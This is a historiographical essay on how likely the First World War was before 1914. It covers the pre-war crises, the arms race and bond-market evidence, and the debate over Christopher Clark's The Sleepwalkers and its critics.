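Any estimate of how dangerous the years after 1914 would have been if war had not broken out has to rest on the years before, when Europe went through four serious crises without a general war. Historians used to treat those crises as steps toward war. Holger Afflerbach and David Stevenson questioned this view in *An Improbable War?* (2007), a collection of essays they edited on European politics and culture before 1914.

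### What people expected

In his own chapter, Afflerbach argues that most Europeans, including many in government, thought a great war unlikely. Frequent war scares need not have convinced people that war was coming. An article in 1914-1918-online cites his observation that there is just as much evidence for the opposite effect, a general expectation that negotiation would prevent war.

People had good reasons to think a general war improbable. In the roundtable on Cambridge Blog, Levy counts only four wars between great powers from 1815 to 1914, all between 1853 and 1871 and lasting less than a year on average. The peace that followed was the longest among the European great powers in at least four centuries. Henry Noel Brailsford, a British socialist who had helped investigate atrocities in the Balkan Wars, believed that "there will be no more wars among the six great powers".

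Soldiers were much gloomier. The chiefs of staff of all the great powers thought war was close and unavoidable, and some civilians had prepared themselves for it. An essay on HistoryNet describes a generation of fit, serious young men at Oxford who may not have expected war that summer but were ready for it when it came. These attitudes can be reconciled, because generals have to think about the war that diplomats are trying to avoid, and because someone can be sure that a war will come one day without expecting it this year.

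People's expectations are also a poor measure of how likely the war was, because they affected what people did. Afflerbach argues that confidence in peace made governments careless. If he is right, the belief that war was improbable helped to cause it. A leader who assumes that somebody will always step in at the last moment can make threats without expecting war. This describes the German government of early July 1914 fairly well, which backed Austria-Hungary on the assumption that Russia would probably stay out.

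### Détente and nervous allies

Friedrich Kießling, a German historian, has studied the many attempts to reduce tension between the two blocs from 1911 to 1914. Britain and Germany worked together to contain the Balkan Wars, and by June 1914 they had drafted an agreement on the Baghdad Railway, a German project in the Ottoman Empire that had worried the British government for years. France and Germany had reached an agreement on Ottoman railways that February.

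Kießling's main point is that détente with an opponent made a government's allies fear that it would desert them, and the government then had to reassure them. Two episodes from 1914 fit this pattern. Grey agreed to naval talks with Russia that spring partly because the Russians were uneasy about his dealings with Germany, and news of the talks alarmed Bethmann. Germany had held Austria-Hungary back during the Balkan Wars, and in July 1914 Bethmann feared losing his ally if Germany did so again.

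Détente was real, but it may not have made war much less likely. It improved relations most between Britain and Germany, while the war began with a quarrel among Austria-Hungary, Serbia and Russia, whose relations had improved much less.

### Four crises without a general war

| Crisis | What was at stake | How it ended | What restrained the powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1905–1906, Morocco | Germany challenged French plans to control Morocco | France dropped its foreign minister, but Germany gained little at the conference that followed | Defeat by Japan had left Russia unable to help France, and Germany had almost no support at the conference |
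| 1908–1909, Bosnia | Austria-Hungary annexed Bosnia over Russian and Serbian protests | Russia and Serbia gave in | The Russian army was in no condition to fight |
| 1911, Morocco | France sent troops into Morocco, and Germany sent a gunboat to Agadir | Germany accepted French control and took part of the French Congo | Britain publicly supported France, and there was colonial land to bargain with |
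| 1912–1913, the Balkans | Serbia wanted a port on the Adriatic, which Austria-Hungary refused to allow | Serbia gave up the port, and the powers created an independent Albania | Germany and Russia held back their allies while ambassadors met in London |

In 1905 and 1909 one side was plainly too weak to fight. Stevenson (2016), in *Land armaments in Europe, 1866-1914*, finds that war was still inconceivable for France and Russia five years before 1914. By 1911–1912 the French General Staff was growing more confident that the two countries could win, and it passed its optimism on to St Petersburg. In July 1914 military weakness did not force either country to back down.

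There was also little to trade in 1914. In 1911 Germany could accept territory in central Africa and claim a gain, but in 1914 Austria-Hungary wanted Serbia's submission, which Russia was determined to prevent. Colonial territory would not have satisfied Austria-Hungary, though some of the proposals made late in July, such as a halt at Belgrade, might have given it a partial success.

The winter of 1912–1913 is the closest parallel to the July Crisis, because it involved the same quarrel and almost the same people. John Röhl recently found archival evidence of how far Germany was prepared to go. On 28 November 1912 Bethmann told the prime ministers of the south German states that if Austria-Hungary had to fight for its position as a great power, "regardless of the cause", Germany must stand beside it. He repeated this in the Reichstag on 2 December. Poincaré, then the French prime minister,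 asked Grey what Britain would do if the quarrel grew into a general war. On 3 December the German ambassador in London reported that Lord Haldane, speaking for Grey, had warned him that Britain could hardly remain a passive observer. In Röhl's account, Germany then withdrew its support, and on 11 December Austria-Hungary decided not to attack Serbia.

If Röhl is right, Britain answered Bethmann's 1912 speech in about a day, whereas in 1914 more than three weeks passed between the blank cheque and Grey's warning. Britain's cabinet was divided in 1914, but Bethmann had also given the blank cheque in private, whereas in 1912 he had told parliament what he would do, which let other governments react.

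However, the British warning may not have been decisive in 1912. Austria-Hungary was getting most of what it wanted by diplomacy, since the powers were prepared to keep Serbia off the Adriatic. Thomas Otte, a historian of diplomacy who took part in the same roundtable, also doubts that German policy was coordinated enough for anyone to start and stop it at will. He thinks the Germans miscalculated in 1914 because they had no plan at all.

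Levy said in the roundtable that what made 1914 different was one of the most important questions still unanswered. He and William Mulligan addressed it in "Why 1914 but Not Before?" (*Security Studies*, 2021), which compares the July Crisis with the crises before it. Long-standing conditions such as the alliances cannot be the whole answer, because they were also present in all the earlier crises, but they may have become dangerous in combination with something new.

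In the roundtable, Levy gave most weight to the growth of Russian power and its effect on Germany. He also cited other changes, including the damage the Balkan Wars had done to Austria-Hungary, the removal of moderating influences on the Tsar in early 1914, and the assassination. The list mixes trends with accidents, and with so few crises to compare, it is hard to tell which of them were necessary for war.

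### The race on land

Stevenson, Afflerbach's co-editor, provides some of the best evidence that Europe was becoming more dangerous. Military spending by the six great powers, including Italy, rose by about 50 per cent in money terms between 1908 and 1913. The rise was steep by nineteenth-century standards but much less dramatic than that of the 1930s. Most of the increase went to armies, and the better-known naval race between Britain and Germany was losing momentum by then.

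The armies were competing mainly for trained men and faster mobilization. Equipment probably took less than a quarter of continental army budgets. Governments called up more of each year's young men, or kept them for longer, and Stevenson shows how the crises pushed them into it:

- After its humiliation over Bosnia, Russia rebuilt its finances and reorganized its army in 1910 so that it could mobilize faster. Stevenson thinks this has the best claim to have started the race.
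- After the Agadir crisis of 1911, Germany decided to put its army ahead of its navy, and passed an army law in 1912.
- The First Balkan War ended Hungarian resistance to a larger Austro-Hungarian army. It also led to a second and bigger German law in 1913.
- France answered the German law by raising military service from two years to three.
- Russia drew up its "Great Programme", which received final approval on 7 July 1914. According to Levy, it would have enlarged the army by 40 per cent by 1917.

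Governments also grew used to moving troops during a crisis. In the winter of 1912–1913 Russia kept about 350,000 conscripts in the army who were due to go home. By early 1913 Europe's armies had nearly three-quarters of a million more men under arms than usual in peacetime.

As a result, the German army was briefly in a strong position that it expected to worsen soon. Moltke told Bethmann in March 1914 that Germany had already carried out most of its 1913 law. France had called up two new classes of conscripts at once, so about two-thirds of its soldiers were raw. By 1916 those men would have been trained, and by 1917 or 1918 new railways would have brought Russian troops to the front up to 30 per cent faster. Germany could not easily pay for another round of army expansion, because it had funded the last one with a one-off wealth levy that needed Socialist votes to pass.

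Stevenson also looks at two earlier arms races. The race between France and Prussia in the late 1860s ended in war in 1870, when Prussia's generals thought it better to fight at once than wait for the French to improve. The race that began in the late 1880s also brought war scares and army bills, but it ended in a fairly stable balance. He concludes that the dangerous moment comes when one side's strength is about to overtake the other's. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, but they show that a general rise in armaments need not end in war.

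He calls the arms race before 1914 a necessary precondition for the war but "by no means" a sufficient explanation, and he finds no conclusive evidence that German leaders rearmed in order to start a war. His evidence suggests that war was more likely in 1914 than in 1908. It does not show that war had become likely, since governments also built up their armies to deter attack and to do better in the next round of bargaining.

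### What investors thought

To measure the risk of war without relying on hindsight, Niall Ferguson collected weekly government bond yields from The Economist for the summer of 1914 (*Earning from History?*, 2008). Investors in London held the bonds of every great power and stood to lose heavily in a war. When investors fear that a government will default or repay them in money that has lost value, they sell its bonds. The price falls, and the yield, which is the interest as a percentage of the price, rises.

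| Yield on government bonds, per cent | 26 June | 10 July | 17 July | 24 July | 31 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 3.33 | 3.30 | 3.29 | 3.33 | 3.55 |
| France | 3.59 | 3.62 | 3.62 | 3.69 | 3.64 |
| Russia | 4.13 | 4.13 | 4.13 | 4.13 | 4.24 |
| Austria | 4.71 | 4.65 | 4.94 | 5.00 | 5.13 |
| Germany | 3.90 | 3.92 | 3.92 | 3.95 | 4.11 |

The earlier crises over Morocco and the Balkans had caused "scarcely a tremor" in London. On 24 July, the day after the ultimatum, the yield on British bonds was the same as it had been two days before the assassination. Ferguson could find no suggestion in the London press that the crisis might harm the markets before a report on page 19 of The Times of 22 July. Within about a week there was a panic. The continental exchanges had closed by 30 July, and London's closed on the 31st and stayed shut until January.

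Ferguson concludes that the war was not highly probable, because otherwise more people would have seen it coming. He thinks most of the usual explanations are "fatally flawed" for this reason.

Austrian bonds are the exception in his figures. Their yield jumped in the week before 17 July, while German yields did not move and Russian yields stayed flat until the last week of the month. Investors seem to have expected Austria-Hungary to get into trouble with Serbia and everyone else to stay out of it. They were wrong, as were the German leaders who hoped for much the same thing.

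Investors may have underestimated the cost of a war as well as its likelihood. Ferguson finds that financiers were more likely than soldiers to believe a war would be short. But hardly anyone thought a great war would be harmless to bondholders. Ferguson (2005), in *Political Risk and the International Bond Market*, quotes the Warsaw financier Ivan Bloch, who predicted in 1899 that war would immediately cut the price of securities by 25 to 50 per cent.

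The calm in the bond market rules out a general belief in London that war was likely, but not a belief that the risk was about 10 per cent, which is high for a war on that scale. The expected loss on a bond is roughly the chance of war multiplied by the fall in price that war would cause. If investors had come to see a one-in-ten chance of a war that would cut British bonds by 25 per cent, the price should have dropped by 2.5 per cent and the yield should have risen from 3.33 to about 3.42, a larger change than any weekly movement in June or July before the final week. But British bonds had lost only 9.3 per cent by the end of 1914, judging from scattered trades while the exchange was closed. If investors had expected a loss of that size, the same one-in-ten chance would have raised the yield only to about 3.36, well within its ordinary weekly movements.

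Investors could also have been wrong. The economist Barry Eichengreen, commenting on the 2008 study, raises the possibility of "disaster myopia", in which lenders take the risk of a catastrophe less seriously the longer it has been since the last one. Those who still worry lose business to those who don't, so prices fail to reflect the danger. By 1914 nobody working in the City had lived through a general European war.

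Ferguson himself wrote that the calm markets of 2008 were evidence only that the world had recently avoided a major war, and were little guide to the future. The calm of June 1914 seems no better a guide. He also suggests, following Keynes, that nobody could have put a number on the chance of a European war. If so, we cannot get that number from bond yields either.

A quiet London market may also partly reflect who was buying which bonds. In the published version of his bond-market study, Ferguson (2006) found that political events moved the London market much less after 1880 than before, and thought the best explanation was that national bond markets had grown more separate. He says even this cannot explain how slowly the market reacted in July 1914. In *Canary in a Coal Mine*, Hanedar, Göktan and İnce (2025) also use bond prices, but find that regional conflicts in Africa and the Balkans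 did lead investors to begin anticipating major wars.

### Five crises are a small sample

Both sides in this debate can infer too much from the record. People who stress how often diplomacy worked tend to assume that each of the earlier crises was fairly safe. But if each of the four had carried a 20 per cent risk of general war, Europe would still have had about a 41 per cent chance of avoiding one in all of them. Even at 30 per cent each, the chance would have been about one in four. Four peaceful endings are strong evidence only against the view that every crisis was more likely than not to end in general war.

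The outbreak of war in 1914 is no better evidence that war had been likely. Unlikely things happen, and historians study the crisis that led to war more closely than the ones that didn't. If we count five crises from 1905 to 1914, one of which led to war, the obvious estimate is a 20 per cent risk of war per crisis, but by a standard statistical test the figures are compatible with any risk from under 1 per cent to about 70 per cent. The calculation also assumes that every crisis was equally dangerous and that none affected the next, and historians disagree about both assumptions.

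### Did each settlement make the next one harder?

Otte doubts that the crises had a cumulative effect. He regards clashes of interest as a normal part of relations between great powers, much as downturns are part of a market economy, and thinks crises let the powers adjust to one another. The two Moroccan crises were, in his view, after-effects of the partition of Africa, and the powers settled them as colonial matters. He thinks it is misleading to picture each crisis as leaving behind a danger for an incident in 1914 to set off.

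He is partly right, and the first Moroccan crisis is his best example. Stevenson finds that it had only limited effects on armaments, although it brought Britain closer to France and Russia. The second crisis is harder to treat as a purely colonial dispute between France and Germany, because it contributed to war in the Balkans. Italy expected France to get Morocco, and in September 1911, before Germany had agreed to this, it attacked the Ottoman Empire to take Libya. As Lebow argues, that attack helped cause the Balkan Wars, which left Austria-Hungary facing a larger Serbia.

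The army laws are the clearest evidence that the effects of successive crises accumulated, because governments justified these laws by pointing to the last crisis. Schroeder's argument that the peaceful settlements reduced Austria-Hungary's security also supports this view, as does Kießling's work on the strain on alliances. Each time a government gave way, as Russia did in 1909, or restrained a partner, as Germany did during the Balkan Wars, it had less freedom to do so again.

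This would explain how a general war could have been improbable in 1906 and a serious danger by 1914, without anyone having planned it. It also blurs the usual division between structure and contingency. The Russian rearmament that frightened Germany in 1914 was part of the structure that Bethmann faced, but it owed much to the way Germany and Austria-Hungary had handled Bosnia five years earlier. If they had offered Russia a conference and a face-saving concession in 1909, Russia would probably still have rearmed after its defeat by Japan, but it might have done so more slowly, and its ministers might have been less determined in July 1914 not to back down again.

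## Christopher Clark's The Sleepwalkers and its critics

In July 1914, Europe's leaders were constrained by several conditions that they or their predecessors had created only a few years earlier. Christopher Clark, an Australian historian who teaches at Cambridge, describes how they did so in *The Sleepwalkers: How Europe Went to War in 1914* (2012). He follows the people who made policy in Belgrade, Vienna, Berlin, St Petersburg, Paris and London, and refuses to name one guilty country. Anderson writes in *Pathbreakers High and Low* that no other work since 1918 has changed the public's understanding of the war's outbreak so much. Clark's book also started the angriest dispute about German responsibility since the Fischer controversy.

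### How before why

Clark writes in his introduction that historians who ask why the war happened look for large and distant causes such as imperialism, armaments or the alliances. As the list grows, the pressure for war seems to build steadily, and the people in charge seem only to carry out what those causes had already determined. Historians who ask how the war happened have to trace the sequence of decisions, and they find people who had their own aims and several options. Clark still wants to know why the war happened, but he thinks the explanation should come from the account of how it did.

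He also thinks asking why the war happened leads quickly to asking who was guilty. The documents are full of answers to that second question, because every government in 1914 called its own intentions defensive and its opponents' aggressive. So many papers survive that a historian can support almost any view of the war's origins by choosing among them. Yet some of the most important are missing. Nobody has found the minutes of the French and Russian leaders' meetings in St Petersburg in July 1914, and the head of Serbian military intelligence regularly burned his files.

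A historian who asks how the war came about still has to choose where to begin, and that choice can bias the account. Clark begins in Belgrade in June 1903, when Serbian officers murdered their king and queen, and he describes the murders in detail. A year after his book appeared, he reviewed Margaret MacMillan's *The War That Ended Peace* in the London Review of Books and complained that she opened with German troops burning the Belgian city of Louvain. He said the scene worked on the reader's emotions and could not explain a war that had already started. The murders of 1903 have more to do with the war's origins, because one of the chief conspirators was later involved in the Sarajevo plot. But opening with them prejudices the reader against Serbia, much as opening with Louvain does against Germany.

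### Serbia, and a promise from Paris

That conspirator was Dragutin Dimitrijević, known as Apis, who went on to run Serbian military intelligence. Clark considers Serbia one of the blind spots in histories of the July Crisis. He describes a country whose army and dominant party both wanted to expand its borders to include Serbs living elsewhere, an ambition called irredentism. In 1911 officers and civilians founded a secret network, Union or Death, to pursue this goal. It is better known as the Black Hand. People in these circles trained and armed the Sarajevo assassins.

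Clark says the Yugoslav wars of the 1990s made it harder to see Serbia merely as a victim of the great powers. He also compares the Sarajevo murders with the attacks of 11 September 2001, which showed how one symbolic event can rule out old policies and make new ones urgent. Like Lebow, he therefore treats them as a real cause of the war.

Clark is correspondingly more sympathetic to Austria-Hungary. Anderson, summarizing the case, notes that the empire had one of the fastest-growing economies in Europe and a higher enrolment in elementary schools than France or Germany. If the empire was not already dying, its wish to defend itself against Serbia looks more reasonable. Trachtenberg disagrees with Clark about other things, but according to Jervis and colleagues, he uses this part of the book to argue that Vienna's grievances were well grounded.

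Clark is less convincing when he argues that Nikola Pašić, the Serbian prime minister, knew about the plot early and in detail. Weinrich (2013), in *»Grosser Krieg«, grosse Ursachen?*, thinks he does not quite prove it. In a discussion on Cambridge Blog, John Röhl examines the surviving papers, which are about smuggled weapons. On 14 June 1914 a Serbian border official reported that four revolvers and some ammunition had gone into Bosnia, and Pašić ordered a stop to such smuggling. The weapons may have been the assassins', although the official's date for the shipment is several days too late. Röhl concludes that Pašić knew nothing of a plan to kill the archduke. Levy, in the same discussion, says there is evidence that Pašić did know.

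Clark's most important argument about the great powers is that France became willing to fight over Russia's interests in the Balkans, which it had been reluctant to do. In September 1912 Raymond Poincaré, then prime minister, assured the Russian ambassador that if Russia was forced into a war with Austria-Hungary, France would treat it as covered by the alliance. *The Great War Revisted or the Last Gasp of the 'Old Hats'?* (2015), a blog post defending Clark, quotes the assurance. Clark calls this change the "balkanization" of the alliance, because a fight on Serbia's border could now bring in France. Clark adds that Poincaré expected an Austrian ultimatum when he visited St Petersburg in July 1914, and urged the Russians to stand firm. Without the minutes, it is difficult to know how hard he pushed.

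Schroeder had already listed the French promise among the actions that wore out the old rules of European diplomacy. Clark puts more emphasis on its timing. If he is right, part of the mechanism that turned a Balkan quarrel into a continental war was less than two years old when the war broke out.

### Who made policy?

Clark objects to picturing the states of 1914 as billiard balls, each solid and moving in one direction. In every capital it was unclear who made foreign policy. Monarchs intervened unpredictably, and generals, officials and ambassadors sometimes pursued policies of their own. In his review of MacMillan, he singles out Nikolai Hartwig, the Russian minister in Belgrade, who constantly goaded the Serbian government into confrontations with Austria-Hungary. Nobody in St Petersburg seemed able to control him. In London, Grey had to protect his policy of friendship with France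 and Russia from his own cabinet.

This made it hard to tell what a government intended. The best-known case is Berchtold's confusion on 30 July, when Moltke and Bethmann were sending him opposite advice. A minister who receives both threats and reassurances from the same country has to guess which to believe, and may well choose the one that fits his fears. Clark also finds that officials grew readier to contemplate war in these years, though this doesn't mean they wanted one.

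Only a handful of people in each country decided on war, but even so few can disagree about which of them is in charge. If they do, a sentence such as "Germany wanted war" partly hides that disagreement. But the Kaiser and his chancellor gave Vienna the same answer on 5 and 6 July, and it was the most important one Germany gave all month.

### Avoidable, but not an accident

Clark does not think the war was inevitable. He is more cautious about Afflerbach's view that it was improbable, but writes that, whether or not one accepts it, this view has the merit of letting contingency into the story. He wants to show how the causes combined to make war possible but not certain, and he thinks the same people and events could have led to other futures. Weinrich reads him as saying that if the assassination had failed, there would very probably have been no European war at all. On that reading, Clark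 rejects both the claim that this war had to come in 1914 and the claim that some general war had to come within a few years.

Many readers took Clark to mean that nobody was to blame. A reviewer in Times Higher Education (*July 1914*) wrote that Clark "returns us" to "an accidental war". Clark gave them some excuse for this reading by calling the outbreak "a tragedy, not a crime". But he also wrote that there was a smoking gun in the hands of every major character, which means they shared responsibility for the war.

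Clark was even clearer in his 2013 review. He praised Sean McMeekin, an American historian who puts most of the blame on Russia, for restoring to the leaders of 1914 their freedom of action and "thus their ethical responsibility". He also complained that those leaders had been good at telling stories in which war was the only option left, which implies that he thought they had other options.

### Too easy on Berlin and Vienna?

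Most of Clark's critics accept that several governments share the blame, but they object that he divides it unevenly. Röhl says that in practice Clark blames Serbia most, followed by Russia, France and Britain, and presents Austria-Hungary as doing its best to avoid war. In an article based on a November 2014 lecture, Röhl (2015) asks what justification the new revisionists have for setting aside the archival discoveries behind Fischer's thesis.

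Stephen Schuker points out that Clark readily blames Russia for its war with Japan and calls Italy's attack on Libya in 1911 unprovoked, but declines to pass judgement on 1914. Weinrich sees the same contradiction in Clark's treatment of Serbia. He says a historian who wants to give up the "blame game" cannot criticize one country's nationalism so fiercely.

Clark and Gerd Krumeich, a German historian of the war, largely agree about what Germany was doing when it gave Austria-Hungary the blank cheque, but they disagree about how responsible that made it. Clark describes German policy as an attempt to find out how much of a threat Russia was, and he doubts that the Germans were knowingly running a great risk. Krumeich also thinks Germany was testing whether Russia was ready to fight, and for that reason he gives it the greatest responsibility for the way the war broke out. Krumeich has the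 stronger argument, because Germany could only run this test by encouraging an attack on Serbia, which would start the war if Russia was willing to fight for it.

Weinrich makes a related point about localization, the German demand that the other powers keep out of the quarrel between Austria-Hungary and Serbia. Agreeing to this apparent way of limiting the war meant letting Serbia lose, because Serbia was a small state worn down by two recent wars and Austria-Hungary was a great power. Weinrich thinks Clark says too little about how much the demand resembled blackmail.

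Mombauer notes that Clark's book leaves out much of the evidence for German scheming before the war. Röhl gives examples of varying quality on Cambridge Blog. In 1916 Moltke complained in a letter of having to sit idle in a war "which I have prepared and initiated", but he had lost his command by then and may have been inflating his own importance. In October 1913 Admiral Tirpitz told senior naval officers that it seemed worthier of a great nation to fight for the highest objective, and perhaps perish, than to give up its future. He was talking about a struggle with Britain for world position, not about Serbia.

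Röhl has stronger evidence from the same month, eight months before Sarajevo. Berchtold recorded that the Kaiser, on a visit to Vienna, promised to stand behind Austria-Hungary and draw the sword whenever its actions made this necessary. But Röhl also asks whether it is "quite unthinkable" that the German military knew of the murder plot in advance, and his evidence for this is little more than a general's request in June 1914 that some reports not be put in writing.

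In the same discussion, Mulligan makes a good argument for Clark's approach. Even if German leaders had been plotting a continental war, he says, the plot would have worked only if Russia and France took up the challenge. A historian who studies Berlin alone cannot explain why they did. This shows that Russian and French choices mattered, but it does not make the two countries as responsible as Germany, because plotting a war is different from responding to the plot.

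Winkler (2014), in *And deliver us from the war guilt*, attacks Clark's claim that the crisis came from a political culture shared by all the powers. He argues that every country had people who wanted war, but that they were far stronger in Germany than in Britain or France because the Kaiser could give the army orders without a minister's countersignature. The Reichstag record shows "great amusement" in response to the Social Democratic leader August Bebel's warning in November 1911 that a world war would be a catastrophe.

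Clark has little answer to this, since he discusses the internal politics of only two belligerents, Serbia and Austria-Hungary, at length. But Winkler goes too far when he says that Bethmann simply gave way to the generals after Sarajevo. The chancellor kept them from starting their own preparations until the last days of July.

Trachtenberg criticizes Clark from a different position, since he too wants to spread responsibility beyond Germany. He complains that Clark leaves out Bethmann's reversal on the night of 29 July. If anything, this omission weakens the case for Germany, because the reversal would have been Clark's best evidence that the German government was trying to avoid a general war. Trachtenberg also thinks Clark misjudges Sazonov. The book presents Sazonov as set against Austria-Hungary, but he was still talking of a "golden bridge" on 27 July.

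Clark anticipated the main charge, writing in the book that sharing out responsibility does not mean minimizing the belligerence and "imperialist paranoia" of German and Austrian leaders, which he said had rightly absorbed Fischer's attention. When a reader, Norman Frink, accused him of slyly playing down the evidence, Clark answered in a letter on the London Review of Books' *Christopher Clark* page that he had met the case for German guilt "head-on" and proposed an alternative to naming a primary culprit.

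The reply does not address Frink's best point, about who acted first. Austria-Hungary began the fighting by shelling Belgrade, and Germany declared war on Russia and France before either had attacked it. An account of how the war came about should give those steps great weight.

### Thomas Otte and the failure of statecraft

In *July Crisis* (2014), the diplomatic historian Thomas Otte also covers all the capitals and rejects the idea of a German plan, but he blames the war on bad statecraft. He argues that every power except Britain acted from a sense of weakness, and that their leaders combined this with a recklessness he finds hard to believe. He says on Cambridge Blog that the Germans were "criminally stupid" rather than criminal in their intent.

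Otte finds something casual about the blank cheque, Germany's promise to support Austria-Hungary. When the Austrian ambassador called on 5 July, the Kaiser first urged caution and warned of serious European complications. After lunch the ambassador appealed to the solidarity of monarchs, and the Kaiser promised his support. The promise gave up Germany's means of restraining Austria-Hungary, which Bethmann badly wanted back by the end of the month.

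Otte finds similar failures elsewhere:

- **Austria-Hungary** missed its best chance. Otte thinks the powers would have tolerated a quick, limited strike, such as the occupation of Belgrade, soon after the murders. But Conrad wanted to destroy the whole Serbian army, which took time to prepare. His plans did not include occupying Belgrade at all, so the proposal to halt there came to nothing.
- **Russia** sent confusing signals. Sazonov spoke violently to the German ambassador and then chatted amiably with the Austrian one. The two compared notes, and both remained convinced until the very end that Russia would not fight.
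- **France** was badly served by its ambassador in St Petersburg, Maurice Paléologue, who urged the Russians to be firm and kept vital news of their mobilization from his own government.

Clark would accept much of this, but he and Otte disagree about Britain. Clark calls the British proposals for mediation "half-hearted", while Otte thinks Grey sincerely tried to keep the peace and understood better than anyone how fragile it was. Otte's defence of Grey's motives is convincing, but it does not settle whether Grey's policy was sound. If Levy is right that an earlier British warning would have made Germany restrain Austria-Hungary, then Grey was also among those who failed.

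Otte's explanation leaves more room than Clark's for individuals to have changed the outcome. A shared political culture would have survived one foreign minister's resignation, but a more competent minister might have asked what Austria-Hungary intended before promising support.

### The book in Germany, 2013 and 2014

The German translation came out in September 2013 and topped the bestseller lists for months. It had sold 160,000 copies in Germany by January 2014 and 200,000 by April. According to History News Network's *Historians' dispute in Germany over a bestseller*, Germans had no established tradition of commemorating the First World War, and many books and exhibitions were making up for it. In a poll for the magazine *Stern* in January 2014, 19 per cent of Germans said their country bore the main responsibility for the war, and 58 per cent blamed all the participants. The poll does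 not show how many of that 58 per cent had thought so before Clark's book appeared.

Winkler wrote of a "Clark effect". In his view, the book's keenest admirers were older, conservative members of the educated middle class, who welcomed Clark as a redeemer from the national self-abasement they associated with Fischer. One journalist declared that the thesis of Germany's main responsibility was dead. People who felt this way still resented the verdict of 1919. The verdict also mattered, as it had in Fischer's day, because of Hitler, who Winkler feared would again be seen as an unfortunate accident.

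The argument was partly about current politics. The political scientist Herfried Münkler, whose own history of the war was also a bestseller, said that Germany could hardly pursue a responsible policy in Europe if it believed it had been "guilty of everything". In January 2014 three historians and a journalist announced in the newspaper *Die Welt* that the question of war guilt had become irrelevant. Münkler and the other four evidently used the same view of 1914 to support opposite policies. As Winkler points out, Münkler wanted Germany to take on more responsibility abroad, while the other four wanted less involvement and distrusted closer European union.

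Historians who disagreed with Clark were slow to answer. Volker Ullrich, who ran the political book pages of *Die Zeit*, complained in January 2014 that their objections had been weak. He also thought the attacks on Fischer's memory resembled the campaign against Fischer in the 1960s. Krumeich, Röhl and Winkler joined the dispute, and the tone soon became personal. A reviewer in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* called Mombauer and another author "Fischer's granddaughters". The blogger who defended Clark dismissed Röhl and Schuker as historians of an older generation who could not accept new research.

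Clark wrote The Sleepwalkers to explain how the European states interacted, not to refute Fischer, but a large part of the German public thought it cleared Germany of blame. Readers in Serbia, where many people honour Princip as a national hero, were outraged because they thought the book blamed their country.

### Watchful but unseeing

Clark explains his title in the last lines of the book, after asking whether the leaders of 1914 understood what a general war would be like. Some plainly did, since French and Russian generals spoke of a war of extermination. But he doubts that they felt the danger the way people later felt the threat of nuclear war after seeing pictures of Hiroshima.

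Clark's example is a report in *Le Figaro* from March 1913. A French surgeon, back from military hospitals in the Balkans, described the crushed bones and shattered chests that French-made artillery had caused, and a colleague proposed banning such guns. The journalist replied that it was good for France's enemies to know what weapons it had, and praised the country's military medicine as marvellous. Clark's sleepwalkers are like that journalist. They were "watchful but unseeing", because they followed their rivals' moves closely but did not see the horror they were about to cause.

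Several historians reject the image of sleepwalking. Gordon Martel writes that the leaders "did not walk in their sleep". Michael Epkenhans wants his colleagues to drop the word because, he says, the men of July 1914 knew exactly what they were doing. Winkler calls Bethmann a gambler making his last throw. These objections mostly don't apply to Clark's definition, because he says the leaders walked towards danger in "watchful, calculated steps". They are fairer as criticism of the title, since most people think of a sleepwalker as someone who does not know he is moving and cannot be held responsible for where he goes.

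The book's evidence only partly fits the image of sleepwalkers. Poincaré tied France to Russia's quarrels in the Balkans knowing that they might lead to war, and the Germans promised to support Austria-Hungary knowing that Russia might fight. They saw the risk of war but underestimated how terrible it would be. Krumeich, one of Clark's sharper critics, similarly thinks the leaders would have behaved differently if they had known the war would lead to battlefields like Verdun and the Somme.

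Even so, not everyone was blind to what war would bring. Moltke, the chief of the German General Staff, had foreseen that it would ruin European civilization, and he still pressed for it. Clark would say that Moltke knew this without feeling it, but it is hard to see what evidence could disprove that. The image of the sleepwalker suits the journalist at *Le Figaro* much better than it suits Moltke.

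## How far historians now agree

Clark and his critics disagree about who was responsible for the war, but hardly any of them think it had to happen. Mombauer reviewed the centenary books in 2015 and found general agreement on this point. She also went further, saying that most historians now think the war did not result from long-term causes. If she is right, most specialists disagree with anyone who treats 1914 as the product of a dangerous structure. Her statement is accurate for some structural claims about 1914 but too sweeping for others.

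### Review essays instead of a poll

Nobody seems to have polled historians on whether the war was inevitable, so the evidence about their opinions comes from review essays and edited volumes. The people who write these have read a great deal, but many have taken sides. Mombauer, for example, still gives Germany the largest share of responsibility. Reviewers also concentrate on new books, and many of the centenary books follow the July Crisis almost day by day. Historians who study five weeks of decisions in that much detail are likely to conclude that the decisions mattered.

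Still, reviewers with different interests agree that most historians think the war was avoidable. Jones (2013), in *As the Centenary Approaches*, surveyed research on the whole war, from generalship to military occupation. She found no consensus on why the war broke out, but wrote that the verdict on inevitability "falls heavily" on the side of those who think it was avoidable in 1914.

### Did this war have to come in 1914?

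Historians agree most widely that this war did not have to come in 1914. Sean McMeekin, who puts most of the blame on Russia, holds this view, as do both Max Hastings's allies and his opponents in the argument over German guilt. Margaret MacMillan, who holds Austria-Hungary, Germany and Russia most responsible, writes that "there are always choices".

McMeekin argues that the arms race cannot explain the war because it was no less advanced during the Bosnian crisis of 1908–1909 than in 1914. Stevenson's figures for military spending are inconsistent with that comparison. McMeekin's argument about the alliance between France and Russia is stronger, because the alliance had left both countries free to decide for or against war ever since 1894.

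Schroeder was the main dissenter, and even he thought the means of preventing the war existed. Interest in his work has revived since 2024, which does not overturn the agreement but keeps a serious structural argument under discussion.

Historians who reject inevitability can still disagree widely about how likely the war was, as Afflerbach, Otte and Röhl do. Afflerbach thinks it was improbable. On Cambridge Blog, Otte says it was "by no means inevitable" but will not call it improbable, because threatening force was an ordinary tool of the great powers. In the same discussion, Röhl says that in 1914 Germany's leaders carried out a "carefully-laid but disastrously miscalculated plan". If he is right, the war was avoidable mainly in the sense that those leaders could have chosen not to start it.

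Mombauer writes that once historians stopped believing the war was inevitable, they realized it was not the product of underlying structures. The claim about structures needs separate evidence, because structures could have been a major cause of the war without making it inevitable.

### Would a general war have come within a few years?

Reviewers say much less about whether a general war would have come soon afterwards if Europe had avoided one in 1914. Jones's verdict concerns 1914, and a historian could accept it and still believe that war would have come in 1916.

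Political scientists have argued this question most carefully, and they disagree. Levy and Thompson think war would probably have come anyway, while Lebow thinks the danger would have passed. The historians Afflerbach and Kießling have drawn attention to what was keeping the peace, which partly supports Lebow.

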